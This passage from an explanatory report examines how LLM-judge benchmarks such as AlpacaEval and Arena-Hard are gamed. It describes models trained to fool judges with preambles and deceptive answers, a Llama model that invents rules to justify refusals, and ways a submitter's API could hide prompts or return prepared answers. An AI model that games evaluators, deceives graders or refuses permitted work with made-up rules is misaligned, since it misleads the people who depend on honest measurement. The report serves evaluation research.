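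Alazraki and colleagues found little evidence that the preambles improved the answers, although many of the preambles resembled a teacher's advice on how to structure an exam answer. Human experts who didn't know which answers had used preambles rated 240 of each kind, and the average rating was 6.24 with preambles and 6.22 without. On mathematics and reasoning questions, accuracy was 44.2% with preambles and 45.9% without.

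Command R7B's mathematics score rose from 3.43 to 6.51 even though the judge had the correct answers to compare with. The answers with preambles had clearer sections and headings, and the researchers suspect that this layout alone accounted for the higher scores. Some of the preambles written for Llama were repetitive and barely made sense to a person, but they still raised its overall score slightly.

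Neither a perplexity filter nor annotators reliably detected answers written with preambles. The filter, set to flag no more than 5% of ordinary answers, missed 90% of answers with preambles but only 4% of those with a tuned nonsense phrase attached. Sixteen annotators who knew about the possible attacks flagged 14% of the answers with preambles and 12% of ordinary ones. They caught at least 95% of answers that contained a fake citation, a claim of popularity or another stock insertion.

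The preambles brought smaller gains than the Llama models' deceptive answers but left nothing for a reader to notice. Each training run needed at most 128,000 calls to the judge, which Alazraki and colleagues estimate cost about $500.

### Remedies

Liu and colleagues tested several ways to stop models from exploiting non-reasoning judges. Larger judges delayed the exploitation and raised the peak score that gpt-oss-120b gave the models, but didn't prevent the later fall. Giving the judge a scoring guide for each prompt, written by gpt-oss-120b, made it agree more with gpt-oss-120b but didn't make training safer. Penalising the model for moving away from its starting point failed at all four strengths they tried.

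They propose training judges on deceptive answers, updating the judges' instructions and scoring guides, and combining several judges or sets of instructions, but did not test these fixes. Their own failed rewrites are a reason to doubt that new instructions would be enough. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* gives another reason, reporting that developers tuned a judge on a small set of examples until it matched human labels 80% of the time, but found only 51.9% agreement on the full set.

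Using several judges would help more if they made different mistakes. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of frontier and open-weight judges, and recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find the errors that judges share. But a developer can also train against several judges. Alazraki and colleagues suggest that rewards from several judges might make preambles transfer better to new judges, though they didn't try it because of the cost and delay.

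These are all laboratory results. Liu and colleagues computed their own Arena-Hard scores and compared them with published results for other models. Neither they nor Alazraki and colleagues report submitting a trained model to a public leaderboard or identify an existing entry that was produced this way. Alazraki and colleagues published their method but kept the trained preamble writers private to discourage misuse. However, a developer could train such a model without intending any deception. Liu and colleagues' training produced manipulative answers even though they had written the judges' instructions to prevent such answers.

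## Submission rules, new judges and replacement benchmarks

Length control and style control adjust scores after judging. Maintainers can also act earlier, by checking where an entry's answers came from, choosing another judge or collecting new questions. AlpacaEval's maintainers offered to check some entries and replaced the judge for version 2.0. The Berkeley group replaced the questions and the judge of Arena-Hard-Auto in 2025.

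### What verification proves

AlpacaEval's documentation asks community submitters for files they have produced themselves: a configuration file, the model's answers to the 805 instructions, the judge's recorded preferences and the weights of the length regression. The configuration file normally includes what other people need to rerun the model, but submitters who generated their answers with different software may leave that part empty.

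To get a model verified, a submitter writes to the maintainers, explains why the model deserves it and waits for approval. The submitter then supplies a script and temporary access keys for the model and the judge. A maintainer runs the script, replaces the community result with the new one and tells the submitter to cancel the keys. The maintainers offer this only to models in the top five because they lack the resources to check the rest. They are presumably short of time, since the keys let them charge the computation to the submitter.

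This procedure would expose a submitter who had edited answers by hand, picked the best of several runs, passed off a stronger model's answers as their own model's or altered the judge's preferences, because the maintainers' run would probably give a lower score. The maintainers also refuse to evaluate the same model twice, so a submitter can't keep requesting runs until one scores higher by chance.

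Verification doesn't help when the model itself writes text that the judge overrates. Snorkel's answers would have been just as long if a maintainer had generated them, and Liu and colleagues' Llama model would still have invented rules to justify its refusals. Best-of-n sampling also passes verification if the script includes it.

The technical requirements leave another opportunity for gaming. The maintainer must be able to run the script without a graphics processor, so developers of a new model will usually have to offer it through an API, an interface that lets other programs send it requests. If the developers run the API themselves, the maintainer sees the answers but not how they were produced. The developers could add a hidden request for detail to every question, or recognise AlpacaEval's public instructions and return prepared answers.

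Submitters also had to ask for verification, and many evidently didn't get it. Excluding the null model, Klu marks the five best AlpacaEval entries of December 2024 as community submissions, meaning that no maintainer had reproduced their scores. At least four of them ranked in the top five, which qualified them for verification. As of 1 October 2024, the best verified score was 21 points below the best community score.

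### Warnings beside the scores

AlpacaEval's maintainers warned at the top of the first version's page that GPT-4 and Claude may favour longer outputs and models fine-tuned on GPT-4's or Claude's outputs. On the page for version 2.0, they replaced this warning with a note that length-controlled win rates reduce GPT-4's length bias, but that GPT-4 may still favour models fine-tuned on its outputs. Further down, they add that the instructions are mostly simple and that the score does not measure safety.

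In the documentation, AlpacaEval's maintainers advise against using it in place of human evaluation for important decisions, such as whether to release a model. They found that automatic judges give more weight to style than to content, including factual accuracy. They also suspect that the benchmark's simple instructions make the best commercial models look closer to open ones than they are.

A general warning doesn't change the ranking or identify the entries it applies to. The WPO model had learned partly from GPT-4 Turbo's answers, which is the case the warning describes. But the table on the 2.0 page lists only rank, name and the two win rates, so a reader would have had to look up how the developers trained the model. The warnings at the top of the two pages also don't mention formatting, tone or text written to mislead the judge.

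### The null model's entry

In October 2024, one of the researchers who had built the null models, using the name xszheng2020, opened the pull request *Add NullModel to AlpacaEval* (2024). Yann Dubois, a maintainer of AlpacaEval and the first author of the paper on length control, asked whether the researchers had tuned the text on AlpacaEval's instructions. He wrote that he would not normally accept such a request, but that this one had value because it made people aware of potential problems.

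The researchers answered that they had not. One of them argued that they had strictly followed AlpacaEval's rules, and that their entry might be more justified than some trained models that had seen the test data. They suggested marking the entry as red teaming, a deliberate attempt to find weaknesses. Dubois agreed, provided that the displayed name included "(adversarial)" and that the researchers put the constant text in a separate file where people could find it. He merged the entry on 23 October 2024.

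Dubois asked about contamination, which means training or tuning on the test questions. A rule against contamination protects a leaderboard from memorised answers, but this attack did not use any of the test questions. The label depends on entrants declaring what they have done, so it does not stop someone from submitting a similar text under an ordinary name. Publishing the text lets other people build a filter for it, but also lets them copy it.

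Neither side proposed a filter or a new grading form in the exchange. The copy of the documentation on Ecosyste.ms contains no rule about constant or adversarial answers, and its list of major updates ends with the length correction on 12 March 2024. Zheng, Pang and colleagues had called for anti-cheating mechanisms, but on the public record the maintainers responded to the null model with a label. They may have adopted a check without documenting it.

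The maintainers could have introduced a new grading form for under $1,300. The repository stores the entries' answers, so they would only have had to run the judge again, at less than $10 for each of the 128 entries of March 2024. But the new scores would not have matched the ones developers had already published. The benefit was also doubtful, since text tuned on paraphrased forms still won when Llama 3 8B was the judge. A script that rejected repeated answers would have stopped the plain null model and left every old score valid.

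### AlpacaEval's change of judge and opponent

AlpacaEval's maintainers had already changed the judge and the reference model in January 2024. They wanted a harder comparison that better reflected the state of the art, and GPT-4 Turbo, the new judge, also cost about half as much as GPT-4. The table shows how the change affected three older models.

| Model | Win rate, version 1.0 | Raw win rate, version 2.0 |
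|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 95.3% | 23.6% |
| Claude | 88.4% | 17.0% |
| Vicuna-13B | 70.4% | 5.8% |

A win rate from one version means nothing in the other, so anyone who quotes an AlpacaEval score also has to give the version.

The new judge was not clearly better than the original. On the maintainers' human-labelled comparisons, a GPT-4 Turbo judge agreed with the majority of human annotators 68.1% of the time, about one point less than the original GPT-4 judge. It chose the longer answer slightly less often, 65% of the time instead of 68%. The Turbo figures are for an earlier judge that did not use probabilities, so the final judge of version 2.0 may have done somewhat better.

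Text written for one judge can fail with a new one, as the null model's tuned text did with GPT-3.5 Turbo. Changing the judge helps only until entrants adapt to the new one, which they can query for a few dollars. The long entries of early 2024, the preference-optimized Gemma models and the null models all scored high on AlpacaEval 2.0.

### New prompts and two judges in Arena-Hard v2.0

When LMSYS introduced Arena-Hard-Auto in April 2024, it listed the benchmark as frequently updated and described MT-Bench and AlpacaEval as static. In January 2025, LMArena was still using the first 500 prompts, with GPT-4 Turbo as the default judge. Arena-Hard v2.0 followed in April 2025 with 750 prompts, all of them new. According to a summary of LMArena's repository, judging requires access to both GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5. The software still supports style control. LMArena's dataset page lists its last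 update as 1 May 2025, so the benchmark has received only one new set of prompts despite the promise of frequent updates.

New prompts remove any advantage from having memorised answers to the old ones. They also remove some of the chance gains developers get from testing many versions of a model on the same 500 prompts and keeping the best. But LMArena publishes the new prompts too, so developers can do the same with them from the day of release.

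New prompts are less effective against a model that has learned to please judges in general. Liu and colleagues' Llama model was trained on other prompts and still scored near the top of version 2.0. Even without deception, training on similar questions can raise scores a great deal, as a dispute about Chatbot Arena shows. Critics claimed that training on the site's data could improve a model's performance there by 112%. Chatbot Arena's maintainers replied that the critics had measured this gain on Arena-Hard, "a static benchmark with 500 data points" that uses a model as the judge and no human labels.

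This is a reasonable defence of the human leaderboard, but it doesn't rebut the claim for Arena-Hard, whose first prompts came from Chatbot Arena's visitors. The gain isn't necessarily gaming, because training on real users' questions may make a model better at answering them. But it does mean that much of the advantage would probably remain with new prompts of the same kind.

Version 2.0 uses judges from two companies, OpenAI and Google, and combines their judgments for creative writing. Suppose both judges would give an entry a fair score of 40%, but a misleading text raises one judge's score to 100% and doesn't affect the other's. If the benchmark averages the two scores, the entry gets 70%, so the second judge halves the gain but doesn't prevent it. Taking the lower score would be stricter, and a 60-point gap between the judges would be a good reason to read the answers.

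Two judges help less when they make the same mistakes. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) compared five open-weight judges and found that judges from different model families disagreed 2.17 times as much as judges from the same family, after adjusting for how they used the scale. A second judge from another company should therefore add more information than a newer version of the first, but mixing families did not reduce the number of judges needed for a reliable result. Hossain and colleagues found that the errors of frontier models from different companies were highly correlated, which is another reason not to count two judges as two independent opinions. Researchers also don't always use a second judge. Liu and colleagues, for example, graded with GPT-4.1 alone.

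### Noise and stated criteria

Some differences between scores come from noise in the judging rather than from quality or gaming. A judge may give a different verdict when it grades the same two answers again, and developers who score many versions and publish the best result benefit from this.

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that an average of 13.6% of verdicts changed on a second run with the judges at a temperature of 1, a setting that makes a model's output fairly random. On a benchmark with 100 questions, that is about 14 changed outcomes, which according to the paper is enough to reverse the order of neighbouring models up to ten points apart. But changes in opposite directions partly cancel. If both directions are equally likely and the changes are independent, the score will typically move by about four points. Models with close scores would then often swap places, but models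 ten points apart rarely would.

More than a quarter of the questions in the study had much higher rates of change and needed at least 15 repetitions for a 90% reliable result. AlpacaEval should have less of this noise because version 1.0 set the judge's temperature to zero and version 2.0 uses the judge's probabilities instead of sampling a verdict.

Small improvements are harder to detect on benchmarks where the judge scores one answer at a time, as in MT-Bench. *Ask Which, Not How Good* estimates a noise floor for several of these benchmarks, which is roughly the smallest difference between two models that the benchmark can reliably detect. The floors ranged from 0.41 to 1.24 points on a scale from 0 to 5. The median improvement that researchers had reported on such benchmarks was 0.28 points, and all 17 MT-Bench improvements in the sample were below MT-Bench's floor. The floors come from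 a common panel of judges and a common scale, so the result doesn't prove that any one of the 17 was false under the original GPT-4 grading, but it suggests that many developers have mistaken noise for progress.

Replacing the judge may not be the best remedy. *Ask Which, Not How Good* attributes the limit on reliability to scoring answers one at a time, and reports that model judges were more consistent with themselves than human experts were. Changing the scoring guide and the scale improved reliability more cheaply than adding questions or judges. The problem is worst among the best models. In a comparison limited to ten current frontier models, differences between the models accounted for only 1.9% to 4.2% of the variation in scores on three of the four question sets.

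Feuer and colleagues' *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (2025) examines how a judge may also depart from the criteria in its instructions. Their earlier factor analysis of GPT-4o's ratings suggested that a judge may not assess correctness separately even when asked to. This limits what maintainers can achieve by rewriting the instructions, and a list of ratings may be less informative than it looks.

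### The leaderboards in late 2026

AlpacaEval's official leaderboard has not changed since 27 December 2024, according to Klu, so it includes no models from 2025 or 2026. In March 2025, Ecosyste.ms listed the same date for the repository's last change. The maintainers added GPT-4.1 as an optional judge in August 2025, but its scores are not comparable with those on the leaderboard. Beam's automated tracker page, *tatsu-lab/alpaca_eval*, classed the project as "dying" in May 2026. The null model still has the highest score in the leaderboard file.

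Researchers still use Arena-Hard, but it is often unclear what their scores mean. In June 2026 Wizwand, a site that collects benchmark results, listed results for both versions under many headings. The best win rate or score under a heading ranged from about 7 to 90.8, and the headings didn't include the judge's name or whether the score used style control. Readers can't compare the scores without those details, even if the scores are accurate.

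LLM Stats, another aggregator, lists Arena-Hard scores for 26 models, apparently without having verified any of them. It describes the benchmark as having 500 prompts, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 as judges, and a 98.6% correlation with human preferences. But Li and colleagues obtained the 98.6% for the first version, which used different prompts and GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, so the new version needs its own comparison with human votes.

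The original judges are also disappearing. The table combines dates from OpenAI's *Deprecations* (2026) with a later notice from OpenAI about GPT-4.1.

| Model | Role | Shutdown date |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-0314 | Reference model on Arena-Hard-Auto v0.1 | 26 March 2026 |
| GPT-4 Preview (11/06) | Judge and reference model on AlpacaEval 2.0 | 23 October 2026 |
| GPT-4-0613, the version behind the plain name "GPT-4" | Later version of MT-Bench's original judge | 23 October 2026 |
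| GPT-4.1 | Judge on Arena-Hard v2.0 | 14 January 2027 |

OpenAI first planned to shut down GPT-4 Preview in March 2026, then postponed the shutdown by seven months. Losing a reference model does little harm because its answers are saved, but without the judge nobody can add a comparable score, verify an old one or test whether a suspicious entry still wins. OpenAI warns that it may retire preview models at short notice, sometimes two weeks, so AlpacaEval 2.0 depended on a judge that was unlikely to last. Liu and colleagues' Arena-Hard scores will soon have the same problem because they came from GPT-4.1.

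OpenAI recommends newer models as replacements, but a new judge can change the scores even if it is just as accurate. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) tested ten reasoning models in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* on several tasks, including checking whether the answers in 600 question-answer pairs were correct. Design choices rarely affected the judges' accuracy but did affect their leniency. More detailed instructions reduced leniency by 28.9 percentage points, and switching models changed it by up to 56.1 points. Leniency matters most when a judge grades one answer at a time, as on MT-Bench, because a lenient judge comparing two answers will often choose the same winner as a stricter one would if it is equally generous to both.

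A Stanford archive holds LMArena's judgments of 72 models on all 500 prompts in the first version of Arena-Hard. Researchers can still use these judgments to test new statistical corrections without access to the judge.
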